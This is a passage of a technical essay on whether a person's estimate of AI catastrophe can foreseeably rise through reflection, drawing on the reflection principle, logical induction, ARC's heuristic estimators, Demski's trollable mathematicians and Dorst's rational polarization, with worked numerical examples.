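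A looser condition suits the researcher better. She should defer to her Sunday self to the extent that she expects that self to have reasoned better than she has so far. The reason comes from van Fraassen (1995), who returned to the principle without relying on Dutch books, in a paper about Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would derange him. According to Huttegger, van Fraassen concluded that someone who violates the principle cannot regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her opinions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors, meaning reasoners that meet their criterion of logical induction, come to defer to their own later probabilities in a similar way, and Carlsmith has to ask whether a later, more frightened version of himself would deserve such deference. The condition does not settle every case, since Dorst (2016) shows in *Evidence* that the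 principle is too strong for people who are rationally unsure what their evidence supports.

Huttegger adds an argument from accuracy that also works for black-box learning. If the researcher thinks 16% is the right response to finding herself at 20%, she should expect writing down 16% on Sunday to give a smaller squared error than writing down 20%. So she can correct her plan for Sunday as well as her figure for Monday.

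Briggs calls people who foresee an uncorrected error self-doubting, and argues that self-doubt is often reasonable and is different from incoherence. To tell the two apart, Briggs checks whether the bets would still lose in situations where the person had different credences. Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that this test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Her objection is to the test, so the drug and spaghetti examples remain as convincing as before.

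### What a week of thinking is worth

Once the researcher has moved to 15%, her expected shift is zero, but she may still have good reason to spend the week thinking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who will conditionalise on free information should never expect to make a worse decision by waiting for it, and should expect to make a better one if some possible answer would change their choice.

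Pettigrew applies the theorem to logic, where getting the information takes time and effort. Garber's scientist, for example, has a credence of 0.4 in her theory, which will rise to 0.75 if she works out that the theory entails the old evidence, and fall otherwise. Suppose she can run an experiment that costs $50,000 and brings in $100,000 if the theory is true. At 0.4 she would expect to lose $10,000, so she would not run it. If she does the derivation first, there is a 40% chance that she will reach 0.75 and expect a profit of $25,000. Otherwise she will skip the experiment and lose nothing. The derivation is worth 0.4 × $25,000 = $10,000, so she should do it if her time costs less than that, even though the expected change in her credence is zero.

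Pettigrew says that someone whose credences fit several sets of weights, as the club member's do, is obliged to think if thinking is worthwhile under all of them. This rule is hard to apply because every set that fits her credences gives some weight to discoveries she can never make, so her estimate of what thinking is worth may be badly off.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar idea for programs in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). A game-playing program can search further along one line of play or another, and each search takes time. They treat a search as an action whose result is like an observation. The result is unknown beforehand, but statistics from earlier searches show how far such results tend to move the program's evaluations. A search is worth running if the chance that it will change the program's choice of move is high enough to justify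 the time.

Statistics like these can also show that estimates tend to shift in one direction. If searching two moves deeper has lowered the evaluation of similar chess positions by a third of a pawn on average, a programmer can subtract a third of a pawn from a new position's evaluation without running the deeper search.

### Forecasting one's own conclusion

The researcher can do the same with her own record. She can forecast in a few minutes where a week of thought will take her, but she is still reasoning when she does this, because she uses how her earlier weeks went to infer what her notes probably support. If she trusts the forecast, she has no reason to wait until the end of the week to use it.

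A few minutes of forecasting can give her half the improvement in accuracy that she could expect from the full week of thinking. Suppose her Sunday figure will be either 10% or 20%, and fully trustworthy either way. Her expected squared error is 0.13 if she stays at 10% all week, 0.1275 if she moves to 15% because of the forecast, and 0.125 if she does the full week of thinking. She would still need the week to find out which figure is right, which could matter a great deal if a decision depends on it.

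She should make the correction only once. According to her record, her first guesses tend to be 5 points too low. Once she has gone from 10% to 15%, her estimate is no longer a first guess, so she shouldn't add another 5 points. She also shouldn't add 5 points to the 10% if she had already allowed for her usual rise when she wrote it down.

She also needs to check what caused the earlier rises. If she spent those weeks talking to worried colleagues as well as rereading her notes, some of the rise came from what they told her, and she should not expect it to recur in a week of thinking alone. Either way, three or four remembered weeks would be weak evidence for a 5-point correction.

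### Errors that a limited reasoner can foresee

The economist Robin Hanson modeled people who know that they make mistakes of this kind. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) is about people who want to follow Bayes' rule exactly but cannot do all the calculations. An earlier version, a chapter of his doctoral thesis *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, treats each estimate as what a perfect Bayesian would estimate from the same information, plus an error. The errors can follow almost any pattern.

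A person in this model cannot remove each error separately, because that would take calculations she cannot do. But she can add one fixed correction to all her estimates in a group of situations that she treats alike. Hanson proves that her expected squared error is smallest when this correction brings her average error in that group to zero. If her quick estimates average 5 points too low, she should add 5 points to all of them. Some will then be too high and others still too low, but she will no longer expect to be wrong in a particular direction.

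Hanson uses this to study disagreement between two people who start from the same prior credences. Suppose each knows that the other disagrees, and each believes that their own average error is zero. Hanson shows that they must also disagree about an average error, with at least one thinking that the other is biased. That average does not depend on private information about the world, so in principle either person could calculate it without learning anything the other knows. Their dispute is like one between two people who knowingly use different approximations to pi, such as 3.14 and 22/7. Hanson concludes that such disagreements are fundamentally not about information.

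The researcher's Monday and Sunday selves are a similar pair, although Hanson does not discuss this case. They have the same information, so Monday's self cannot defend her 10% by saying that Sunday's self will know more about the world. If she foresees a higher figure and still keeps her estimate at 10%, the disagreement must be about which of them reasons badly.

Hanson grants that computing an average error exactly would be extremely hard. The estimated error also depends on which situations a person groups together. If the researcher's worry usually rises by 5 points when she rereads her notes on AI and falls by 5 when she rereads her notes on pandemics, pooling the two gives a correction of zero. Treating them separately gives her a corrected estimate of 15% for AI, but one based on only half as many past weeks.

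## Does logical induction forbid a foreseeable rise in p(doom)?

Logical induction does not forbid a single p(doom) from rising foreseeably for a few years. It requires only that no efficiently computable trader, meaning a strategy for buying and selling bets on claims, can exploit a reasoner without limit at prices equal to the reasoner's credences. A reasoner that meets this requirement cannot forever keep expecting its credences to rise, but a person's p(doom) can rise for years, as the person expected, without breaking the rule.

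Garrabrant and colleagues developed the theory for mathematics, but they point out that it needs only claims that are true or false and a process that announces facts about them over time. The claims could be about the pixels of a webcam image, so the subject matter does not prevent traders from betting on an AI catastrophe before 2100.

### A climb from 5% to 30%

Suppose a person's probability of an AI catastrophe before 2100 is 0.05 in January 2027, rises by five percentage points every January until it reaches 0.30 in 2032, and then stays there. A trader who notices the pattern can buy a ticket for 5 cents and sell it five years later for 30. No strategy can make more than 25 cents a ticket from the climb, because the price never falls, so the trader can never sell a ticket and buy it back for less.

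A trader with $1 could buy 20 tickets and make $5, and one who bought a million tickets would make $250,000. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, neither exploits the person, because exploitation requires a single trader's possible winnings to grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. A trader can profit from the climb only once, so the climb does not violate the criterion, however obvious it was in advance.

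In van Fraassen's example, a single sure profit of 18 cents for the bookie was enough to show that something was wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues deliberately use a weaker standard, because a reasoner that has to learn logic as it goes will lose some bets.

The criterion would forbid a p(doom) that swung between 0.05 and 0.30 forever, because a trader could make 25 cents on every swing. The price of any one claim must eventually settle, and a p(doom) that climbs to 0.30 and stays there meets that requirement.

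The ordinary rules of probability are stricter. Since 0.30 is six times 0.05, a person at 0.05 should assign at most a one-in-six chance to ever reaching 0.30. Anyone who was sure of the climb in 2027 broke those rules. Someone who sees only the record of the climb can conclude much less, because as many as one in six coherent people could have a rise of that size.

### Five years that do not count

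Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the changes a logical inductor expects in its own credences shrink toward zero, but only in the limit. For any margin of error, the reasoner's present credence eventually stays within that margin of the credence it expects to hold later, but the theorem does not specify the day from which this is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. In their example, every price is set to zero on the 23rd day. The climb from 0.05 to 0.30 takes 1,826 days, and a logical inductor's prices could be that bad on every one of them. So no finite record of a reasoner's credences, whether it covers one credence or thousands, can show that the reasoner fails the logical induction criterion.

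Most of their theorems concern endless sequences of questions, with a new question each day. Asking the same question every day also counts as a sequence, so the theorem about expected changes applies to a single p(doom). But it only guarantees that any predictable drift in the estimate will die out eventually, and a claim about events before 2100 will be resolved by 2100 anyway.

The criterion also excludes only those trends that a trader can find quickly enough. The trader's computing time on day n may grow like n² or n³, for example, but not like 2ⁿ. If foreseeing a rise in p(doom) requires a longer calculation than that, the reasoner may miss it without fault, even if a logician with a faster computer sees it coming. This exemption hardly helps the researcher with the notes, because she foresees her rise by remembering how earlier weeks went, which takes very little computation.

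### No general deadline for learning

It would help to know how long a logical inductor may take to learn, since a person could then ask whether five years was long enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general answer can be computed. Suppose a program f takes any claim A and any margin ε, and returns a deadline with this property:

If A is a theorem, the inductor's credence in A is above 1 − ε on every day after f(A, ε).

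We can show that f cannot exist by running two searches side by side for any claim A. The first goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of A. The second looks for a missed deadline, which is a margin ε and a day after f(A, ε) on which the credence in A is still 1 − ε or lower.

If A is a theorem, the first search will eventually find a proof, and the second will find nothing because the inductor meets every deadline for a theorem. If A is not a theorem, the first search will find nothing, but the inductor's credence in A will settle below 1. For a small enough ε, that credence stays below 1 − ε from some day on, so the second search will find a missed deadline.

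One search or the other always succeeds, so together they would reveal whether any given claim is a theorem. Applied to claims of the form "this program eventually stops", they would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. (This last step assumes that the axioms prove only true claims about programs.)

The result rules out any single program that gives deadlines for learning all claims. Learning could still be fast on some questions, and the result leaves open whether somebody could find deadlines for a narrower class, such as claims about digits of pi. Nobody has a deadline for arguments about AI risk, though. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, among other gaps, that the theory lacks usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need.

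Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill that gap. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, introduces logical induction by its original criterion, which rules out only unbounded profit. The open problem in the same section is to find explicit finite bounds, but on the length of certain proofs that let two programs cooperate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) addresses a related problem. It shows that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic give probabilities that no program can compute, and that the most natural way of relaxing the rules doesn't solve this. A logical inductor's prices on any one day are computable, but the values they converge to are not.

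### What the inductor leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion, but they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is very slow, and they list several other drawbacks. One is that a user has no obvious way to make it concentrate on claims relevant to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The researcher concentrated in this way when she chose to reread her notes on AI, and the theory gives no way to judge whether she chose well.

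The algorithm may also make poor use of old evidence. It gets better over time at finding patterns in facts it already has, which partly explains how Einstein could gain confidence from Mercury's orbit. But it finds new theories only by trying every efficient way of detecting a pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it explains much less about how a reasoner should come up with a good theory. They also have no guarantee that it gives sensible answers about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a proven theorem were false. People who are unsure whether some safety method can work in principle may be asking such a question without knowing it.

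### One judgment among many

However, a p(doom) is rarely the only judgment of its kind that a person makes. The researcher probably also has credences about whether companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time, whether governments will act on warnings, and whether a particular safety method will work. She forms them with the same habits, so if she tends to stop thinking at the first reassuring argument, she may start out too optimistic on all of these questions and become less so later.

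Suppose she takes up a new question every month, and her probability always starts near 0.05 and ends near 0.30 a few years later. A trader can buy a ticket on one question for 5 cents, sell it later for 30, and repeat with the newest question. It makes 25 cents each time, without end, and never has more than about 5 cents at risk. The criterion does forbid this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor always eventually raises the claims in such a sequence to some level, its first prices for later claims must eventually be at least about that high. This holds even if the questions are never resolved, because the trader profits by reselling.

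As with van Fraassen's bookie, though, the profits don't show which price was wrong. To find out, the researcher needs some claims that get resolved. If about 30% of the claims she ended up putting at 0.30 turn out to be true, she should start higher. If only 5% do, she should distrust her later thinking.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's average error on a series of questions shrinks to zero if it learns the answers to earlier questions before it has to assign a probability to the next. They illustrate why this feedback is needed with claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of pi. A credence of 0.5 in each claim is reasonable, but after a large block the average error is still large, because nearly all the claims so far have turned out the same way.

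Questions about AI risk could easily form such a block. If a hundred of them all depend on whether people can correct very capable systems, they count for little more than one question. The researcher would do better with questions that resolve within months and for separate reasons, such as whether a particular safety test will catch a planted fault.

Those short questions may be too unlike p(doom) to be a guide, since quick feedback can correct a habit in one area but not in another. The researcher can partly get around this with two records. Her other long arguments about AI can show whether she drifts, even though most of them will not be resolved soon. Her resolved questions can show whether her later figures are usually better than her first ones. She still has to assume that this also holds for the long arguments, and no theorem about logical inductors can justify that assumption.

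Any record of her revisions is finite, so she could drift on every question in it and still satisfy the criterion. Ordinary statistics is more useful here. Suppose she has revised 40 credences by thinking alone, 30 up and 10 down, each by ten points. A trader who bought one ticket on each question beforehand and sold it afterwards would have made $2. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the chance of 30 or more rises would be about 1 in 900. This record is much better evidence of a habit of revising upward than a single rise from 0.05 to 0.30, and she should allow for that habit in her next p(doom).

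### A similar standard for choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a related standard for decisions, which also depends on repetition. The agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

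The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of actual rewards from promised rewards in those tests grows without limit.

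Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control, and the winner pays the reward it predicted and collects the reward its advice brings in. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can eventually bid again, but the total handed out per round shrinks toward zero.

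For example, the agent might repeatedly choose between a fixed payment and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of pi is 1. If it cannot predict the digits, it will learn to take the ticket when the fixed payment is less than 50 cents and the payment when it is more. But it does not have to value the ticket at 50 cents from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, and they settle for an agent that learns over many decisions.

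Someone deciding what to do about AI risk has an even harder problem than someone betting on Goldbach's conjecture. The theory's agent learns which hypotheses to trust by repeatedly acting on them. If it acts on a hypothesis that wrongly predicts a good outcome from releasing a dangerous system, the result could be a catastrophe that prevents any further tests. The theory doesn't account for this risk, because it assumes that there is always another round and that the agent aims only for the highest reward in the present one.

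## Can the arguments seen so far push an estimate in a foreseeable direction?

True arguments can push an estimate in a foreseeable direction if someone, possibly the reasoner, selects which ones the reasoner sees. Logical induction follows credences from day to day, but selection is easier to study if we ignore time and compare the estimate a reasoner would make after seeing some of the arguments with the one they would make after seeing more.

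### Guesses that a later argument can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from how mathematicians guess at things they cannot prove. A random whole number between 1 and N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who knows of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities. There should then be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so the guess gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

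The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one. Noticing that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even rules out every pair except 2 and 3. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimated count by about 30%. Christiano and colleagues point out that a probability reached this way accounts for coincidences but not for the chance that someone will notice a new connection. A person who reports such a probability has therefore not said how far she expects it to move.

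Christiano and colleagues would like a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that could make such guesses about any quantity. Its estimate of a quantity Y after reading an argument π is written G(Y | π). Like a proof checker, it only processes the arguments it is given, but it always outputs a number. The 2022 paper lists six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates, and repeating or reordering the arguments should change nothing. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. They did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they expect even a good estimator to fail that requirement.

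### The sum of twenty digits

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true value, 78, so the first proof, though valid, moved the estimate slightly away from the truth.

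The first of their two formal properties is iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller subset.

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

An estimator that has read only some of the arguments should expect the rest to leave its estimate unchanged on average. Before reading the proof about √101, the estimator can work out that its next estimate will be 85.5 plus the digit. The ten possible results range from 85.5 to 94.5 and average 90, its present estimate. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to arguments instead of observations.

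An estimator can pass this test and still make predictable errors. Suppose it moves twice as far as it should after each proof, so that a 9 for √101 takes it to 99 and a 0 takes it to 81. Its next estimate still averages 90, so nobody can foresee a drift. But if the estimate lands above 90 it is probably too high, and if it lands below 90 it is probably too low. The second property, error orthogonality, rules this out. It applies to any other quantity X and any two sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π:

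G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of X. Let X be the digit for √101, let Π and Π₁ both consist of the proof about that digit, and let Π₂ be empty. A good estimator's remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits and is unrelated to X, so the product averages zero. The overreacting estimator's error averages 4.5 minus the digit, and the product averages −8.25. A person with the same fault would be too worried after each frightening argument and too relieved after each reassuring one, but their estimates would show no overall trend.

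### How much do two arguments overlap?

Both properties concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so a program could satisfy them trivially by repeating its present estimate whenever somebody asked what it would estimate after reading more. The properties also give very little guidance on how it should answer an ordinary question, such as the one about the digits.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete standard, under which the errors must average out over a collection of similar problems. They tested it on a sum with one term for every way of dividing a group of items into pairs. There are 654,729,075 ways to pair twenty items, so adding up all the terms would be tedious. Each argument gives the total of some of the terms, and the estimator has to combine these totals.

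Suppose two arguments cover 100 terms each. If they have no terms in common, the best estimate adds both totals. If they cover the same 100 terms, adding the totals would count everything twice, so each should get a weight of 1/2. With 50 terms in common, the best weight is 2/3 each. The right weights depend on how much the arguments overlap, and the 2024 paper proves that computing this overlap is, in general, at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can combine such arguments exactly, but they found a fast approximate method for arguments that do not overlap too much.

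People who weigh arguments about AI also have to judge how much the arguments overlap. "Companies will be in a hurry" and "safety tests will be too short" could be two reasons for worry or mostly one. Someone who gives full weight to each new version of a worry will predictably become more worried with each one.

The standard also did badly on a problem where combining three reasonable estimates to average out their errors sometimes gave a negative answer for a quantity that could not be negative. The choice of which problems count as similar also seemed arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this standard could not replace the two original properties, and they had no other formal version of their principle that they found satisfactory.

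### Estimating what a neural network does

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind both papers, turned to a narrower goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It aims to estimate a neural network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution, including the inputs' averages and how they vary together, and works out layer by layer how the network changes that distribution, without running any inputs through it. For networks of a fixed depth, they prove that the method produces precise estimates faster than sampling,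 by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

This is progress on accuracy, but it does not provide the missing rule for combining arbitrary arguments. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay critical of the programme, reports that the plan now involves a family of estimators with different computing budgets. That plan is more relevant to how further thinking changes an estimate, because one could use a low-budget estimator to predict the output of a high-budget one.

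*Competing with sampling* also gives an example which suggests that an estimator could satisfy the principle even though others could easily predict its revisions. Suppose the estimator starts from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. The Alignment Research Center wants it to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 when n is large, because no argument connects the inputs it has tried with the rest. Most onlookers would bet that the next output will also be 1 and that the estimate will rise slightly again. The Center accepts this predictability because it wants the estimator to rely on an explanation of the network, and it expects a short one to exist if the output is always 1. The researcher with the notes has no such reason to ignore a pattern in her past revisions, even if she cannot name the argument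 that will cause the next one.

### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Abram Demski's essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a "troll" who tries to mislead a reasoner by choosing which true theorems to prove. The reasoner is fairly conventional. A program can compute its credences, which obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". It gives no theorem a credence of 0, and it conditions on each theorem the troll proves.

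Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in some unsettled claim x. The troll looks for a theorem t that the reasoner has not seen proved and considers at most 50% likely if x is true. The troll then proves "x implies t", which is true because t is true. In the table, the reasoner also considers t 50% likely if x is false.

| Possibility | Before | After a proof of "x implies t" | After a proof of t itself |
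|---|---|---|---|
| x is true and t is true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x is true and t is false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x is false and t is true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x is false and t is false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Credence in x | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The proof removes half of the ways for x to be true and none of the ways for it to be false, so the odds on x fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a credence of 1/3. By repeating this with new theorems, the troll can lower the credence to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten proofs to less than 0.1%. Proofs of the form "not-x implies t" raise it again. If nobody ever proves or refutes x, the troll can keep the credence swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 forever, using only valid proofs. If somebody settles x, the credence may be badly wrong until then.

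The troll never runs out of suitable theorems, because no program can correctly sort all provable sentences from all refutable ones. If the reasoner thought every theorem more than 50% likely supposing x, it would think every refutable sentence less than 50% likely, and a program could use those credences to do the sorting. The argument for this version of the result is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. Demski's version, in which the reasoner conditions on t being provable, rests on further assumptions that the later essay *Questioning GLS-Coherence* calls highly questionable. Another follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, argues that a troll with less computing power can succeed by using theorems that each shift the odds less.

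Demski gives a milder example from real mathematics. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make a person less confident in the axiom.

The reasoner satisfies conservation of expected evidence throughout. Before the first proof, it gave "x implies t" a credence of 3/4. It expected its credence in x to go to 1/3 if the implication was true and to 1 if it was false, which averages to 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the credence it already had. But the implication could not have been false, so the reasoner, like the club member who overlooked who the founders were, gave weight to a discovery nobody could make.

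The troll misleads by telling the reasoner only what t means for one side. The last column of the table shows that a proof of t itself would have left the credence in x at 1/2, because it would have removed as many ways for x to be false as for x to be true.

### Eisenstat's lottery

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes starting credences, found by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, that limit what a troll can do. The reasoner imagines that nature announces sentences by lottery. Each sentence has some fixed chance of coming up in each draw, and nature discards any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in x is the probability that x will eventually be announced. When it sees a proof of t, it conditions on t having come up next as well as on t being true.

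Suppose x and not-x each have a 1% chance in every draw. As long as neither is settled, the credence in x must be at least 1%, because x could be the next sentence announced, and at most 99%, because not-x could be. No choice of theorems can push it outside this range. The credences also converge in the long run, to values that depend on which sentences nature announces but not on their order.

The protection is weak for most sentences. The chances in the lottery must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that, for any margin, however small, a troll can still move the reasoner's probability for all but finitely many sentences from within that margin of 0 to within that margin of 1. The swings must eventually stop. The reasoner also never learns that a troll is choosing the theorems, because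 it always assumes that they come from the lottery.

### Allowing for what a speaker leaves out

A better defence is to ask why the speaker chose this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman with a box that might contain a diamond. He must say only true things, but he can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer should consider that the salesman was looking for good things to say and might have left out other signs.

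Suppose a helper proves the value of each of the twenty digits that is 5 or more and says nothing about the others. There are nine such digits, and they add up to 60. Someone who takes the proofs at face value raises their estimate after each one, until it reaches 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who knows the helper's rule can infer that the other eleven digits are between 0 and 4, and expect them to average 2. That person's estimate is 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, much closer to the true total of 78.

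Christiano and colleagues raise a similar case, in which an argument adds up only the positive terms of a sum. They leave open whether the estimator should have to notice this selection or something else should mark the argument as poor. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still lists an estimator that resists adversaries as something to build.

Listeners rarely know a speaker's rule in advance, and Demski later proved that they cannot always work it out. Specifically, no listener can meet all four of these conditions: a program can compute her credences; her credences in a claim and its denial always add up to 1; she is certain that the speaker says only true things; and she gives some probability to every honest sequence of remarks that a program could produce.

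The proof uses a speaker who recites the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order. If the speaker follows this list for long enough, the open-minded listener must become more than 50% sure that the speaker will keep following it as far as any given theorem. Since she trusts the speaker, she must then be more than 50% sure of every theorem and less than 50% sure of every refutable sentence. Her credences would again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

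In practice, a listener can consider only a few kinds of speaker, such as a neutral one and one who reports only high digits, so speakers who follow some other rule will mislead her. A logical inductor can leave more possibilities open, because its credences in a claim and its denial need not add up to 1 on any given day. Its credences also eventually settle, whatever order the theorems arrive in, though a selective speaker could still mislead it for years.

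### Searching on one side

Demski was less concerned about trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by the order in which they look at proofs. The researcher who spends a week with her notes could easily do this. Suppose her estimate is 10% and she works out that an AI catastrophe would require AI systems to be running much of the economy. She had thought this only 50% likely even if a catastrophe was coming, so she halves the odds of one, and her estimate falls to about 5%. Had she kept going, she might have found that her assumptions about economic growth imply that AI will run much of the economy whether or not there is a catastrophe. If she had also thought this 50% likely without a catastrophe, she should return to 10%. Her estimate fell because, like the troll, she had looked at only one side, in her case what must be true if there is a catastrophe.

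Her credence can also drift upwards. Suppose she searches her notes only for flaws in her reasons for optimism. She thinks each search has a 60% chance of finding one, which would raise her credence from 10% to 13%. If she finds nothing, her credence should fall to 5.5%, because 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 10%. But people easily ignore an empty search. If she stays at 10% whenever she finds nothing, her expected credence after one search is 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 10% = 11.8%, and her credence will probably keep rising as long as she keeps searching.

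As with the boater, the surer she is of finding something, the less finding it should change her credence. If she was 95% sure that an hour's search would turn up a new reason for worry, finding one should raise her credence from 10% to 10.5% at most. A particular reason could justify a larger rise if it is much stronger than she expected, but in that case a weak one should leave her less worried than before.

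She has one advantage over the buyer of the box, because she knows what she was looking for. Before each search, she can write down how likely she is to find something and then lower her credence if she doesn't, but she can't do this for arguments she never thought to look for. If her notes and habits of thought lead her mostly to reasons for worry, the reasons for optimism will remain largely unexplored even after a week of careful record-keeping.

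## Can it be rational to expect your own reflection to move you one way?

Some philosophers think it can be rational, because a person can't always tell what her evidence supports. The researcher's estimate drifted upward because she mistakenly ignored her empty searches. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a person can foresee a similar drift in her own credences without making any mistake.

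Dorst illustrates the underlying idea with three engineers who share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois has a credence of 0.5 that it is safe, and Hiedi has a credence of 0.9. Mil is unsure which of them has read the evidence correctly, and settles on 0.7. Suppose Mil then learns that 0.7 was the right response to the evidence. Dorst thinks she should drop to 0.6, whereas the reflection principle implies that she should stay at 0.7. His reason is that Mil was inclined to doubt that the plane was safe and went as high as 0.7 only because she respected Hiedi's expertise, but she now knows that Hiedi misread the evidence.

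### Missing letters

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, describes a case where someone can foresee which way her own belief will change. A fair coin toss determines which puzzle Haley will see, and each puzzle is a string of letters with dashes for the missing ones. If the coin lands heads, some English word fits the string, as "planet" fits P-A-ET. If it lands tails, no word fits. Haley has seven seconds to look, and then gives her credence that a word fits.

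If she finds a word, she should be certain that there is one. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. Suppose that when there is a word, she finds it half the time. On the standard view, she learns only that she found nothing, so her credence that there is a word should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Dorst thinks she can also respond to subtle hints that the letters are word-like, even though she can't be sure whether she has picked up on any.

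| What happens | Chance | Credence on the standard view | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average squared error | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

In Dorst's model, Haley expects to shift upward by about 8 points. Yet she shouldn't move to 0.58 before she sees the puzzle, because the coin is fair and moving early would raise her expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.257. She shouldn't avoid the puzzle either, since she expects the search to make her much more accurate.

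The weak point is that anyone who knew Haley was responding rationally could tell from her credence whether there was a word, because in the model she ends at 2/3 only if there is one. Dorst replies that she can know her credence is 2/3 and still doubt that 2/3 is the rational response. If she could be sure it was, she would know whether there was a word, and her expected shift would be zero again.

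Dorst's view also limits how much she can expect to move. His earlier paper replaces the reflection principle with a weaker one called Trust. Supposing that her later evidence will make H at least t likely, H should be at least t likely for her now. It follows that:

P(H) ≥ t × (the chance that her later evidence will make H at least t likely)

Trust therefore allows the researcher to expect her credence to rise or fall on average. But like conservation of expected evidence, it rules out thinking that good reasoning is more than 50% likely to double her credence.

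Dorst thinks looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a missing word. Suppose the researcher thinks one of her reasons for optimism is 50% likely to contain a flaw. Her p(doom) would be 14% if it did and 6% if it didn't, which averages to 10%. If her search works like Haley's, her credence in a flaw will rise to 7/12 on average, and her p(doom) to 10.7%. The shift from one search is small, but she might do many searches.

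### Many searches in a row

Suppose Haley does hundreds of these puzzles, each with its own coin. At the start she is 50% confident that more than half the coins will land heads. But her average credence in heads will rise to about 58%, so she can predict that she will end up almost certain that most of them landed heads.

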